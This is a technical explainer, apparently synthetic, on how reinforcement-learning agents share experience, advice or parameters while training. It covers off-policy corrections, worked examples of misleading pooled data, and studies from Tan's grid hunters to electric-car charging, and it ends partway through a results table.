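# Sharing Experience Between Reinforcement-Learning Agents While They Learn

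## How agents learn, and what changes when they share while learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. This usually takes a lot of experience, but agents learning the same task might each need less if they share what they learn. In online transfer, agents that are still training pass each other records of what happened, advice on what to do, estimates of how good a situation is, or complete solutions. In offline transfer, a new agent learns from a fixed record or from another agent that has already finished learning.

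### States, values and the Q-learning update

At each step, an agent observes a state $s$ and picks an action $a$, and the environment returns a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$. Together these form a transition, $(s, a, r, s')$. The transitions of one episode, in order, form a trajectory, or rollout. For a language model, a rollout is one complete answer to a prompt. The agent picks actions according to its policy, $\pi(a|s)$, which gives the probability of each action in each state. In most current work the policy is a neural network.

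Rewards can come late, so the agent has to judge an action by what follows it as well as by what it pays at once. The usual measure is the return, a sum of future rewards in which a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks the later ones:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. This example comes from the book-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The value function $V_\pi(s)$ is the return an agent can expect from state $s$ if it follows policy $\pi$. The Q function, $Q_\pi(s,a)$, is the return it can expect from $s$ if it first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$.

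Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, keeps an estimate for every pair of state and action and corrects it after each transition. It first works out a target $y$, the value that the new transition implies:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b)$$

Here $b$ runs over the actions open to the agent in the next state. The old estimate then moves towards the target:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big(y - Q(s,a)\big)$$

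The difference $y - Q(s,a)$ is the temporal-difference (TD) error, the gap between the old estimate and the one implied by the reward and next state the agent has just seen. The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the estimate moves. The target includes the agent's own estimate for the next state, so early in training the agent is correcting one guess with another that is only slightly better informed.

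*Reinforcement Learning* applies this to a corridor of three cells, with a reward of 1 for stepping off the far end, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\eta = 1$ and all estimates starting at 0. In the first episode the agent takes five steps, wandering, to reach the reward. The estimate for the final move becomes 1, and the other estimates stay at 0. In the second episode the estimate for the move out of the middle cell becomes $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, and at the start of the third the estimate for the move out of the first cell becomes $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. These three estimates are now correct, after nine steps in total.

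Suppose a second learner, with a blank table, received only the three useful transitions and replayed them from last to first. It would learn the correct values of 1, 0.9 and 0.81 in three updates, without taking a step of its own. If it had instead copied the first agent's table after one episode, it would have received one correct value and two zeros that should have been 0.9 and 0.81. The transitions were accurate as soon as the first agent recorded them, but its value estimates needed more updates.

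### Learning from data that another policy produced

The second learner can use those transitions because Q-learning is an off-policy method, which means it can learn from experience that some other policy produced, whether an older version of itself, a human demonstrator or another agent. An on-policy method, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), needs data from the policy it is currently training. Variants of PPO dominate the training of language models.

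Off-policy learners usually keep a replay buffer, a store of past transitions from which they draw training batches at random. They can use each transition in many updates, and the random draws break up the correlation between consecutive steps. A replay buffer also makes sharing easy to implement, since an engineer only has to write one agent's transitions into another agent's buffer.

Q-learning is guaranteed to converge to the right values, whatever the source of the data, if it stores its estimates in a table, its learning rate decays suitably, and every pair of state and action keeps occurring. With a neural network in place of the table, the guarantee no longer holds, and training can diverge. A network also spreads each correction across similar states, so it matters which states fill the buffer and in what proportions.

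Methods that adjust the policy directly have to allow for the fact that a different policy chose the actions. Their standard tool is the importance weight, a ratio of action probabilities:

$$\rho = \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_b(a|s)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the learner's policy and $\pi_b$ is the behaviour policy, which produced the data. If the learner would pick an action with probability 0.6 and the source picked it with probability 0.2, the weight is 3, because the action appears in the source's data only a third as often as it would in the learner's own. Weighting can't correct for actions the source never takes, because its data contains no examples of them.

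The weights multiply over a whole trajectory. The environment's probabilities appear on both sides of the ratio and cancel, but the product can still become enormous. Ten steps with a weight of 3 each give 59,049, and that single trajectory then dominates the batch. Practical methods therefore cap the weights. Espeholt and colleagues found in 2018 that a cap of 1 worked best for their system, IMPALA. Capping is still current practice. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (Liu, Ram and colleagues, 2026) keeps such ratios within a narrow band around 1 when one model trains on another's answers. Capping introduces some bias, since under a cap like IMPALA's the learner evaluates a policy somewhere between its own and the source's.

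Many off-policy methods apply the ratio for one step only, which corrects for the difference in actions but not in states. The learner still trains on each state as often as the source visited it, and correcting that too would require a ratio of state distributions.

### Several learners in one environment

Everything so far assumes an environment whose rules stay put. A Markov game, the standard model for several agents in one environment, drops that assumption from each agent's point of view. It consists of a set of agents, a set of states, and for each agent a set of actions and a reward function. The next state depends on the current state and on the actions of all the agents together. What agent $i$ experiences as "the environment" is therefore

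$$T_i(s'|s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} T(s'|s,a_i,a_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j|s)$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of everyone except $i$. The other agents' policies $\pi_j$ sit inside the formula. When they learn, $T_i$ changes, even though the underlying rules $T$ do not.

Suppose two robots, A and B, share a doorway. At first B moves at random, and A gets through about half the time. Later B learns to hurry through, so A's old transitions no longer reflect how B behaves. Importance weights on A's own actions do not correct for this, because the environment's probabilities have changed between recording and training and so no longer cancel in the weights.

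Agents can also share experience without acting in the same environment. In *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Castagna and Dusparic (2023) gave each agent its own independent copy of Cart-Pole, the classic exercise of balancing a pole on a moving cart, and ran the copies in parallel. Liu and colleagues gave their language models the same prompts, and no model's answer changed another's task. In set-ups like these, agents affect each other only through what they share, so any effect of sharing is much easier to isolate.

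### The offline pattern

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) describe the strict form of learning from a fixed dataset. A policy, possibly unknown, collects the data once. The dataset does not change during training, and the learner does not interact with the environment until training ends. Problems arise when the learner's policy comes to favour actions that the dataset hardly covers. *Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that value estimates for these actions can be arbitrarily wrong, because training updates the estimates only for actions in the dataset.

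The source can also be an agent that has finished training. In *FAST* (2025), a learner scores how closely its task resembles earlier ones and takes the policy for the nearest match from a repository of pretrained policies. The scoring is meant to prevent negative transfer, in which borrowed knowledge makes the learner perform worse than it would have alone. *ASALT* (2026) connects the new learner's network, layer by layer, to the networks of several pretrained agents, so the learner can use their internal representations as it trains. In both cases, knowledge passes only from the pretrained agents, which no longer change, to the learner.

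Researchers use the word "online" in different ways. Levine and colleagues call learning online when the agent collects its own data as it learns. Castagna (2025), in *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis with the same title as the earlier paper, calls transfer online when it continues throughout the receiver's training, even if the source is a finished expert. Online transfer in the strict sense requires that the source and receiver both still be learning. *ASALT* meets both of the looser definitions, because its new learner can train by interacting with its environment and draws on its sources throughout training. But those sources are frozen, so its transfer is offline under the strict definition.

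### What changes when the source is still learning

Castagna began with offline experiments because they pose fewer problems. A nearly optimal source has explored for far longer than a new agent, so it very probably has something to teach. A source that is still training may not, and it is still changing. Castagna observes that even a finished teacher's advice can go out of date once the student has improved and the advice starts to overwrite better choices. When two agents share while learning, both are changing, and the receiver can assume only that the source may be better in some situations. It needs a way to identify those situations.

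Agents that share while learning also influence each other. According to Castagna, agents that work on a task side by side are likely to become good at different, narrow parts of it, so each may have skills the other lacks. Castagna and Dusparic therefore choose the source agent again at every transfer. But mutual influence also allows an agent's errors to return to it. If agent A overrates an action and agent B adopts the estimate, the two will agree when they are later compared, but their agreement is no evidence that the estimate is correct.

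Sharing between learners also changes the data they collect later. A shared item changes the receiver's policy, the new policy leads to different states, and those states fill the buffer from which the receiver later shares. An offline dataset, by contrast, stays the same however the receiver uses it. This feedback can be the main benefit of sharing, when one agent's lucky find sends another to explore nearby. It may also weaken the reason for sharing. Liu and colleagues argue for exchange because different models explore different regions of the solution space, but models have less to exchange once sharing has made them similar.

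A fixed dataset can be shared all at once, but agents that are still learning have to decide when to share and how much. Castagna and Dusparic allowed a transfer every 200 to 400 episodes, depending on the task, but none during the first 600 episodes of Cart-Pole or roughly the first 2,500 of two harder games. The batches ranged from 100 to 5,000 transitions. Early in training, the source has little useful experience to share, but by the time a late transfer arrives, the receiver has already done its own exploration. Sharing also adds communication overhead. One advice scheme that Castagna uses for comparison has all the agents synchronise at every decision.

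Finally, the receiver can test what it has borrowed. If it adopts an estimate that is too high for some action, it will tend to take that action, get less reward than expected, and correct the estimate through the TD error. A learner confined to a fixed dataset cannot do this. The correction works less well for estimates that are too low, because an agent seldom tries an action it rates as bad. Under a common exploration rule that picks at random one time in ten, an agent with two actions takes the lower-rated one on only one in twenty visits to a state, so such an estimate can persist for a long time.

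Offline transfer can also have this advantage. In Castagna's offline study, new agents trained on a batch of transitions from an agent that had finished training, then continued learning in the environment, where they could check what they had learned from the batch. However, they could not send the result back to a source that would learn from it.

### What agents can share

- Transitions: the receiver adds another agent's $(s, a, r, s')$ records to its own training data.
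- Action advice: the source names an action for the receiver's current state, and the receiver takes it in place of its own choice.
- Value estimates: the source passes on its Q-values, and the receiver lets them influence which action it picks.
- Parameters: the agents merge the weights of their networks or, in the extreme case of parameter sharing, all use and train one common network.
- Verified successes: the source hands over a complete solution that an automatic check has confirmed, and the receiver trains to reproduce it.

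The kinds of information agents share differ in how far the receiver has to trust the source. Advice and value estimates are only as good as the agent that supplies them. A transition from an unskilled agent still accurately records how the environment responded, at least if the environment doesn't change, although such an agent may record little of interest. A verified success requires less trust because a program has checked the answer, but this is possible only for tasks where a program can do so.

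These ways of sharing also differ in how much the agents must have in common. Merging parameters requires networks of the same shape, and sharing transitions requires the same states, actions and rewards. Text is easier to share between different models. The models that Liu and colleagues trained together split text into different units, so their system decodes a peer's solution into plain text and re-encodes it for the receiver. Liu and colleagues also tried sharing only the scores that each model's answers earned, which needs no conversion.

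For a long time, what a method shared depended on whether the source was an expert or another learner. In Castagna and Dusparic's 2023 survey table, every earlier method that shared transitions needed an expert, while the methods that let learners swap roles shared actions or Q-values. The later thesis lists an exception from 2022, in which Gerstgrasser and colleagues had learners send each other transitions with a high TD error.

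### Many actors, one learner

Large training runs often gather experience on many machines at once, which is different from sharing experience between learners. In IMPALA (2018), many actors run copies of a policy and send their trajectories to one central learner, which updates a single network. The copies lag slightly behind the learner, so the learner applies capped importance weights to their data. *Reinforcement Learning* credits the method with training one agent to play all 57 games of a benchmark at a high level. Language-model training has since adopted a similar design. Liu and colleagues cite several systems from 2025 that separate generating answers from learning, and these also have to manage data from slightly outdated policies.

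Distributed training such as IMPALA shares some of its mathematics with experience sharing, since the data is off-policy in both cases. But an IMPALA actor has only experience to send. It runs an older copy of the learner's policy and learns nothing itself, so there is no second learner for the exchange to help or harm. In most cases, counting the policies being trained is enough to tell the two apart. By this test, full parameter sharing is a form of distributed training, because several agents act but only one network learns.

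Methods with a centralised critic are harder to classify. Each agent trains its own policy, while a shared value estimator learns from the states and actions of all the agents. Castagna treats these methods as a separate but related field because they aim for coordinated behaviour, whereas transfer aims to improve each agent's independent policy.

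## Two worked examples of misleading borrowed data

An accurate record of one agent's experience can still mislead another agent that learns from it. Two small calculations with invented numbers show how. In the first, the agents act alike but meet different states, while in the second they meet the same state but have different partners. Both calculations use plain averages, so they leave out the quirks of neural networks, such as the fact that one network can fail on the same data from which another learned well.

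### Example 1: different states

Four learners face the same choice, and each episode lasts one step, so the value of an action is its average reward. A risky action pays 1 in state A and 0 in state B. A safe action pays 0.5 in both. Learner 1 meets A 90% of the time, perhaps because it starts in a different place, while the other three meet A only 10% of the time. All four are still exploring and pick each action half the time. Their value estimator receives the same input in A and B, so it can store only one number per action.

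Learner 1's own records put the risky action at $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$, which is correct for the states it meets. Now suppose the four learners pour equal numbers of records into a common buffer:

$$\frac{0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1}{4} = 0.3$$

The safe action now looks better, so learner 1 switches to it and earns 0.5 per step instead of 0.9. Its peers lose nothing, because the risky action is worth 0.1 to them and they choose the safe one with or without the pool.

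The damage depends on learner 1's own-data share, the fraction of its training data that it generated itself. With a share of $f$, the estimate is $0.1 + 0.8f$, which exceeds 0.5 only if $f$ is more than one half. In the equal pool, $f$ is one quarter, so the estimate is 0.3, and adding more records in the same proportions only brings the average closer to that value. Trial and error doesn't correct the estimate either if all four learners explore at the same rate. Learner 1 still tries the risky action now and then and usually gets 1, but its results make up only a quarter of the new records.

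There is a general result behind this. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2025), in *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs*, studied Q-learning by an agent whose summary $z$ of its observations doesn't pin down the true state $s$. They proved that the estimates converge, but to the values of an artificial problem with the reward

$$r_\mu(z,a) = \sum_s r(s,a)\,\zeta_\mu(s|z)$$

Here $\zeta_\mu(s|z)$ is how often the true state is $s$ when the summary is $z$, under the policy $\mu$ that gathers the data. In Example 1 there is a single $z$, and the frequency of A is 0.9 in learner 1's own data and 0.3 in the pool. The theorem assumes one fixed data-gathering policy. The pool has four sources, but the averaging is the same.

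### Weighting by state

Importance weights on actions don't help here. Every learner picks the risky action with probability 0.5, so each weight is $0.5/0.5 = 1$. Even if the peers preferred one action, the weight for a given action would be the same in states A and B because no agent can tell them apart, so weighting could not change the relative influence of data from the two states. This matters for methods such as Shared Experience Actor-Critic, which weights peers' data by action probabilities.

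The missing correction is a ratio of state distributions, $w(s) = d_{\text{own}}(s)/d_{\text{peer}}(s)$, where $d$ is how often an agent meets each state. For A it is $0.9/0.1 = 9$, and for B it is $0.1/0.9 = 1/9$. The weighted average of the peers' records is then

$$0.1 \times 9 \times 1 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{9} \times 0 = 0.9$$

In longer tasks the learner's policy influences which states it meets, so the ratio changes as it learns. In *Off-Policy Policy Gradient with State Distribution Correction*, Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2019) multiplied each policy update by a state ratio and an action ratio. They also built a small example in which the policy must treat two different states alike. With the action ratio alone, the average update is zero for every such policy, even if the value estimates are perfect, so the learner never improves. Adding the state ratio makes the average update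 $(1+\alpha)/4$, where $\alpha$ is the probability of the better action. This is always positive, so $\alpha$ rises towards 1.

They then trained policies on fixed datasets for Cart-Pole and an HIV treatment simulator, running each method ten times. The version with the state ratio ended with better results on both tasks. On the HIV task, the version without it barely improved on the policy that had collected the data.

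In practice, the learner has to estimate this ratio. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) proposed weighting states instead of whole trajectories, which avoids multiplying weights over many steps but still requires the estimate. Researchers still take this approach, and *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) describes a family of methods that estimate the ratio from a balance condition, which requires the frequency of a state to equal the contribution from episodes that start there plus the contribution from arrivals from other states.

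In Example 1, giving A's records a weight of 9 and B's a weight of 1/9 also requires distinguishing between them, which the value estimator can't do.

### How much a weighted record is worth

Weighting restores the right average but makes it less precise. Of 1,000 peer records of the risky action, about 100 come from A, and these carry nine tenths of the total weight. The usual way to express the loss is the effective sample size, the number of the learner's own records that would give an equally precise estimate. A common rule of thumb divides the number of borrowed records by the mean squared weight, which here is

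$$\sum_s \frac{d_{\text{own}}(s)^2}{d_{\text{peer}}(s)} = \frac{0.9^2}{0.1} + \frac{0.1^2}{0.9} \approx 8.11$$

By this rule, 1,000 peer records are worth about $1{,}000/8.11 \approx 123$ of learner 1's own. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) expresses the same sum through the Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. If the distributions match, the sum is 1 and every borrowed record counts in full.

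The figure of 123 is rough. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) points out that the rule depends only on the weights, not on the quantity being averaged. In Example 1, where rewards are exactly 0 or 1 in each state, the 1,000 peer records are worth only about 12 of the learner's own if it divides the weighted sum by the number of records, but roughly the full 1,000 if it divides by the sum of the weights. The rule is close to correct when rewards also contain a lot of random noise unrelated to the state.

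The mean squared weight also appears in the analysis by Liu and colleagues, whose language models train on each other's answers. Their weight compares how likely the learner and its peer are to give a particular answer, and their bound on the variance of the corrected update grows in proportion to the mean squared weight.

Leaving the weights out can be worse than accepting this drawback. The same analysis includes a case with three possible answers, one of them right. In one version, the learner gives the right answer a third of the time, one wrong answer about 63% of the time and the other 4% of the time. Its peer gives the learner's rarer wrong answer 92% of the time. Unweighted training on the peer's data therefore mostly penalises an answer the learner hardly ever gives. Each penalty raises the scores of the other two answers in proportion to how often the learner already gives them,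 so its more common wrong answer gains the most. On balance, the learner becomes less likely to answer correctly.

### When the learner can tell the states apart

If the value estimator can distinguish A from B, it learns from the same pool that the risky action is worth 1 in A and 0 in B. Learner 1 then takes the risky action in A and the safe one in B, and earns $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.95$, more than the 0.9 it earned from its own data when the estimator couldn't distinguish the states. Learner 1 needs no state weights, because the number of B records no longer affects the estimate for A.

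The peers' data now helps learner 1. If each learner contributes 1,000 records, only about 100 of learner 1's records come from B, while the pool has 2,800 from B. Learner 1 could reach 0.95 using only its own data, but with noisy rewards it would take longer to learn what to do in B.

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, found a similar effect in much larger tasks. They trained one policy on many variants of a task, with a value estimator that could not distinguish between the variants. In their simplest example, the better of two actions gives a reward of 1 in an easy variant and 0.2 in a hard one, and the worse action gives 0.9 and 0. The estimator settles at 0.6, the average of the better action's two rewards. The worse action in the easy variant therefore looks 0.3 better than expected, and the better action in the hard variant looks 0.4 worse.

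The consequences are milder than in Example 1 because the same action is best in both variants and the estimate is only a baseline for judging rewards. In the simplified setting the researchers analysed, the policy still reaches the right answer, but less directly, and the delay can be a problem when training time is limited. When they gave a label for each variant to the estimator but not to the policy, average normalised returns on unseen levels of 16 video games rose by 40.8% with the better of two designs. They also tried a separate value network for each terrain in a walking task, and it learned much more slowly than a shared network with labels. The pooled data was useful as long as the estimator had a label showing where each record came from. However, these experiments trained a single policy, so they don't measure transfer between learners.

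### Example 2: different partners

Two learners meet repeatedly, and each time both decide at once whether to approach. A learner that approaches gets a reward of 0.5 if the other learner approaches too, and −0.5 otherwise. A learner that stays put gets 0. Approaching is therefore worthwhile if the other learner approaches more than half the time. At present, learner 1 approaches 80% of the time and learner 2 only 10%, independently of each other.

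In 100 meetings, both approach about 8 times. The table shows what learner 2 would conclude about approaching from different sets of records.

| Records used by learner 2 | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Its own | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Learner 1's | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| Both, unweighted | 90 | 16 | 17.8% |
| Both, with action weights | 20 | 9 | 45% |

Learner 2's own records are right. Its partner approaches 80% of the time, so each approach earns it $0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$ on average. The unweighted pool gives an average of $-0.32$. Action weights reduce the error. Learner 2 approaches an eighth as often as learner 1, so learner 1's 80 attempts count as 10, with one success. But the pooled success rate is then 45%, still below the break-even point, so learner 2 wrongly stops approaching.

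The example has only one state, so every state ratio is 1 and weighting by state changes nothing. The records differ because learner 1 collected its records with a partner that rarely approached, whereas learner 2's partner usually does. Action weights do not correct for that difference.

Learning separately would not guarantee a good outcome here. Learner 1 has a 10% success rate in its own records, so it has good reason to stop. If it does, learner 2's figure of 80% will soon be out of date.

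### Partners that have changed

That last problem arises even if agents share nothing, as it did for the two robots at the doorway. A learner's own old records are much like records made with a different partner. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017) tested two remedies in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Earlier researchers had mostly kept the buffer short or done without one.

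Their first remedy is an importance weight on the partners' actions. With each transition, the agent stores the probability that its partners' policies gave to the actions they took. When it later trains on the transition, it compares that with the probability under their current policies:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \frac{\pi_{-a}^{\text{now}}(u_{-a}|s)}{\pi_{-a}^{\text{then}}(u_{-a}|s)}\,\big(y_i - Q(s,u_a)\big)^2$$

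Here $u_a$ is the agent's own action, $u_{-a}$ stands for its partners' actions, and the squared term is the TD error from ordinary Q-learning.

The same ratio corrects the estimate in Example 2. Learner 2's partner approaches with probability 0.8, while learner 1's partner approached with probability 0.1. Learner 1's successes therefore get a weight of $0.8/0.1 = 8$ and its failures a weight of $0.2/0.9 = 2/9$. Its 8 successes count as 64 and its 72 failures as 16, which gives the correct rate of 80%.

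In practice, such large weights make training unstable, so Foerster and colleagues kept them between 0.01 and 2. With a cap of 2, learner 1's records would imply a success rate of 50%, which is the break-even point. The formula is also exact only if every agent sees the full state.

Their second remedy is to mark when each record was collected. They added two numbers to each observation, the training iteration and the exploration rate at the time, and called the pair a fingerprint. The network can then learn different values for different stages of its partners' training, much as the estimator in Example 1 can learn different values for A and B.

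They tested both remedies in small StarCraft battles of three marines against three and five against five. A separate learner controlled each marine on one side, and each marine saw only part of the map. Ordinary replay, despite its outdated records, beat having no replay buffer in every setting. With networks that had no memory of earlier steps, importance weights helped slightly and fingerprints helped a great deal, but combining the two added nothing. Late in training, when the agents explored little, most old records received tiny weights and so contributed little to learning. With fingerprints, the network could still learn from all of them.

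The two remedies helped networks with memory less, and neither helped them in the three-marine battles. Foerster and colleagues explain that such a network can already infer a record's age from the behaviour it shows, since allies that move at random must be early in their training.

### One network for 900 agents

*How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026) returns to the fingerprint idea under full parameter sharing. Weng and Lee placed 900 agents on a 30-by-30 grid, where each repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Mutual cooperation gave each player a reward of 1, and mutual defection gave 0. An agent that defected against a cooperator got $1 + D$, and the cooperator got $-D$. Each agent saw only its own last action and those of its neighbours. All 900 agents shared one network, which learned for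 95,000 steps from a single buffer of their transitions. Weng and Lee then switched learning off and measured cooperation over 5,000 further steps, with 30 random seeds per setting.

Cooperation fell steadily as either $D$ or the amount of exploration during training increased. The largest $D$ at which at least 55% of actions were still cooperative dropped as exploration increased. Training remained stable. At $D = 0.25$, the gap between the network's values for cooperating and defecting shrank towards zero.

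Adding the exploration level and training progress to each agent's observation made cooperation much less sensitive to exploration. Either signal alone helped only in some settings, and with the exploration level alone, agents under heavy exploration ended up cooperating less than with the unmodified network. These signals are nearly the same as those in the StarCraft fingerprint, but they probably work differently here, because the buffer never held early and late behaviour at the same time. It held 90,000 transitions, or about the last 100 steps of 900 agents.

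Weng and Lee tested whether the shared network caused the collapse by randomly splitting the agents into ten groups of 90, each with its own network. The largest $D$ that sustained cooperation again fell at first, but then levelled off and partly recovered under heavy exploration. They conclude that sharing one network across the whole population contributes to the collapse.

The evidence for this is weak, because the grouped agents cooperated far less overall. Weng and Lee had to lower the cut-off from 55% to 15% to find a threshold for them, so they compare only the trends. Splitting the network also changed which policies an agent's neighbours follow. With one network, they all follow the same policy as the agent, but with ten random groups, about nine in ten follow a different one. Each network also learned from a tenth as many agents.

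Less cooperation doesn't necessarily mean worse learning, either. In any single round of this game, defecting earns a higher reward whatever the neighbour does, so a learner with accurate estimates might well defect. Weng and Lee also report no run in which all 900 agents learned separately, so we can't tell from their results whether sharing a network reduced cooperation compared with independent learning.

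## Early experiments with hunters in a grid and transfer in parallel

In the two worked examples, borrowed data misled a learner because the source met different states or had a different partner. One of the earliest experiments on sharing between learners largely avoided both problems. Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether agents that communicate while learning do better than the same number of agents that don't, and what drawbacks communication has. The number of agents must be the same because two hunters will catch prey sooner than one even if they share nothing. According to Tan, nobody had made this comparison before.

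### Hunters and prey

Tan's agents were hunters on a small grid, chasing prey that moved at random. At each step a hunter moved up, down, left or right. It received a reward for landing on a prey's cell and a small penalty for every move without a catch. Each hunter saw only the cells around it. Its state was the position of the nearest visible prey relative to itself, or a default value if it saw none. The hunters learned by tabular Q-learning, and Tan counted the steps they needed per catch during training and after their policies had settled.

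Some hunters shared sensations, each sending the other its latest move and what it could see. A hunter with no prey in view could then use its partner's sighting. When the hunters could see far, sharing made them faster both during and after training. At the shortest range, sharing slowed training and made no difference afterwards, because a short-sighted partner lost the prey before the other hunter could learn to catch up. Sharing sensations only lets the agents see more, and they still need the connection after training. It isn't transfer, because the agents don't pass on anything they have learned.

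The same is true of Tan's joint tasks, in which two hunters had to close in on one prey together. Hunters that could also see their partner learned slowly at first, because their tables had many more states to fill. Eventually they needed clearly fewer steps than independent hunters, which often chased different prey.

Transfer came in when Tan let hunters share episodes or policies. There were two hunters and one prey, and either hunter could catch it alone. Tan compared independent learning with four alternatives:

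- Same policy: both hunters used and updated one table.
- Policy averaging: each hunter had its own table, and every 10, 50 or 200 steps both adopted the average.
- Episodes from a peer: the hunter that made the catch sent its whole episode to the other, which replayed it to update its own table.
- Episodes from an expert: both hunters replayed episodes from a hunter that always took the shortest path to the prey.

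Policy averaging and exchanging episodes between peers are online transfer in the strict sense. Sharing a single table is not, because there is only one policy to train, and neither is learning from the expert, because the expert had nothing left to learn.

All four groups learned faster than the independent hunters, and the group with the expert learned fastest. Tan found no conclusive evidence that any of the remaining three was better than the other two. Every group ended up performing at the same level as the independent hunters, so sharing didn't lead to a better final policy.

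The task suited sharing well. The hunters were identical and described prey by relative position, so they probably met similar states about equally often. The prey moved at random regardless of what the hunters did, so one hunter's learning didn't make the other's records out of date. A partner's behaviour would have mattered in the joint task, but Tan tested only shared observations there, not shared episodes or policies.

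The comparison also doesn't show why peer episodes helped. A hunter that replays its partner's episode gets new information, but it also makes extra updates that the independent hunters didn't make. A comparison with independent hunters that replayed their own successful episodes would have shown how much of the gain came from the additional training. The replays also weren't especially efficient, because they ran from the first step to the last. In the three-cell corridor described earlier, an agent starting with a blank table needs three such passes to learn what it could learn from one backward pass.

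Tan also worked out upper limits on communication. With one common table, each hunter sends an observation, an action and a reward at every step. Exchanging episodes takes about as much communication when there are few hunters, but the amount grows with the number of recipients. Averaging requires sending whole tables, so communication increases with how often the hunters average. A hunter that sees two cells in every direction has 26 possible observations and four actions, so its table has 104 entries. The best interval between averages also changed with how far the hunters could see, so an engineer would have to find it by trial.

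### Transfer without waiting for the source

Tan's hunters learned from each other while still training, but they all had the same task. Research on transfer between different tasks mostly trained agents in sequence, with the source finishing before the receiver began. Taylor, Dusparic and colleagues (2013) objected in *Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Systems Through Parallel Transfer* that this often hides much of the training time, because the source's training should also count if engineers train it only to help the receiver.

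Taylor and colleagues' alternative, Parallel Transfer Learning, lets every agent be source and receiver at once. At each step, an agent decides whether it has something useful to send, then accepts or discards what it has received. Agents send value estimates for particular states. The team compared three rules for choosing the state: the one whose value had just changed most, the one the agent had visited most often, or a random one among those whose values had settled.

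If two agents describe states in the same way, an estimate can go directly from one table to the other. Otherwise the system needs a mapping, which designers have usually written by hand. One automatic approach projects the states of both tasks onto the features they share, then matches each source state to a receiver state. The 2013 experiment didn't test mapping, because all its agents controlled electric cars in the same neighbourhood. A year later, in *Accelerating Learning in Multi-Objective Systems through Transfer Learning*, Taylor, Dusparic and colleagues made mappings a formal part of the method but left mapping between distinctly different objectives for future work.

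An agent that knows nothing about a state accepts whatever value it receives. If it already has an estimate, it checks which way that estimate has been moving. Suppose the estimate has risen from 1 to 2 and then to 2.8. A received value of 4 fits the trend, so the agent merges it, but it discards a value of 0. If the agent's own estimate has almost stopped changing, it probably has little to gain from merging. The 2014 paper also describes a simpler option, a weighted average:

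$$Q_{\text{new}} = (1-\lambda)\,Q_{\text{own}} + \lambda\,Q_{\text{received}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ shrinks as the agent gathers more experience of its own.

Merging single entries works only if both agents' values are on the same scale. Suppose the receiver values two actions at 4 and 5, while a source with doubled rewards values them at 8 and 10. Copying both of the source's values would preserve the ranking, but averaging only the first pair raises the first action's value to 6, so the worse action now looks better. *Channel Selection for Wi-Fi 7 Multi-Link Operation via Optimistic-Weighted VDN* (2023) extended parallel transfer to groups of agents that learn at the same time, and the problem came up again, since the way rewards were scaled across groups affected how well the transfer worked.

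### Charging electric cars

The 2013 experiment simulated six houses, each with an electric car and a learning agent to charge it. The houses shared a transformer that could supply only two cars at once. On an average day, each car needed 3.5 hours of charging and was available for 11.5 hours, so if all six were at home together, they needed 21 of the 23 charging hours the transformer could provide. Taylor and colleagues ran the simulation three times, for 30 months each, and counted how often the load exceeded its target.

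Sending the most visited states gave the best early results. But agents kept sending the same few states, and performance soon levelled off. Sending settled values had almost no effect until some values had settled, and performance improved slowly after that. Sending the values that had changed most gave poor results at first and the best results in the end.

Taylor and colleagues then compared this last rule with no transfer and with sequential transfer. Parallel transfer took 7.74 months to overtake agents without transfer, so its effect was negative for about a quarter of the run. It took another 1.93 months to overtake agents that had started with knowledge from a neighbourhood with a larger or smaller transformer. By the end, it roughly matched sequential transfer from the best source, which had trained on the same neighbourhood with different rewards.

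Each sequential source had already trained for 30 months. If that time counts, parallel transfer was quicker, since its entire run ended before a sequential receiver could have started. If a suitable source already exists, sequential transfer is better at first and no worse later. Taylor and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that the two can also be combined.

### Faster learning, with a shaky baseline

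The 2014 experiment had nine cars, and each agent had three objectives: charging its car, limiting the load on the transformer and keeping the total load smooth. An agent kept a separate table of action values for each objective, along with priorities that determined which objective took precedence when they conflicted. It could share action values, priorities or both. The agents took account of their neighbours' objectives even without transfer, so the baseline is not fully independent learning.

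The table gives averages over ten runs, measured after training. The peak-to-average ratio is the highest load divided by the average load, and the load change is the average difference in load between one time step and the next. Lower values are better for both measures.

| What agents shared | Ratio after 9 days | Ratio after 19 days | Ratio after 29 days | Load change after 9 days (W) | Load change after 29 days (W) |
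|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 1.95 | 1.84 | 1.80 | 806 | 1,131 |
| Action values | 1.83 | 1.68 | 1.69 | 2,898 | 1,285 |
| Priorities | 1.79 | 1.72 | 1.69 | 2,494 | 1,445 |
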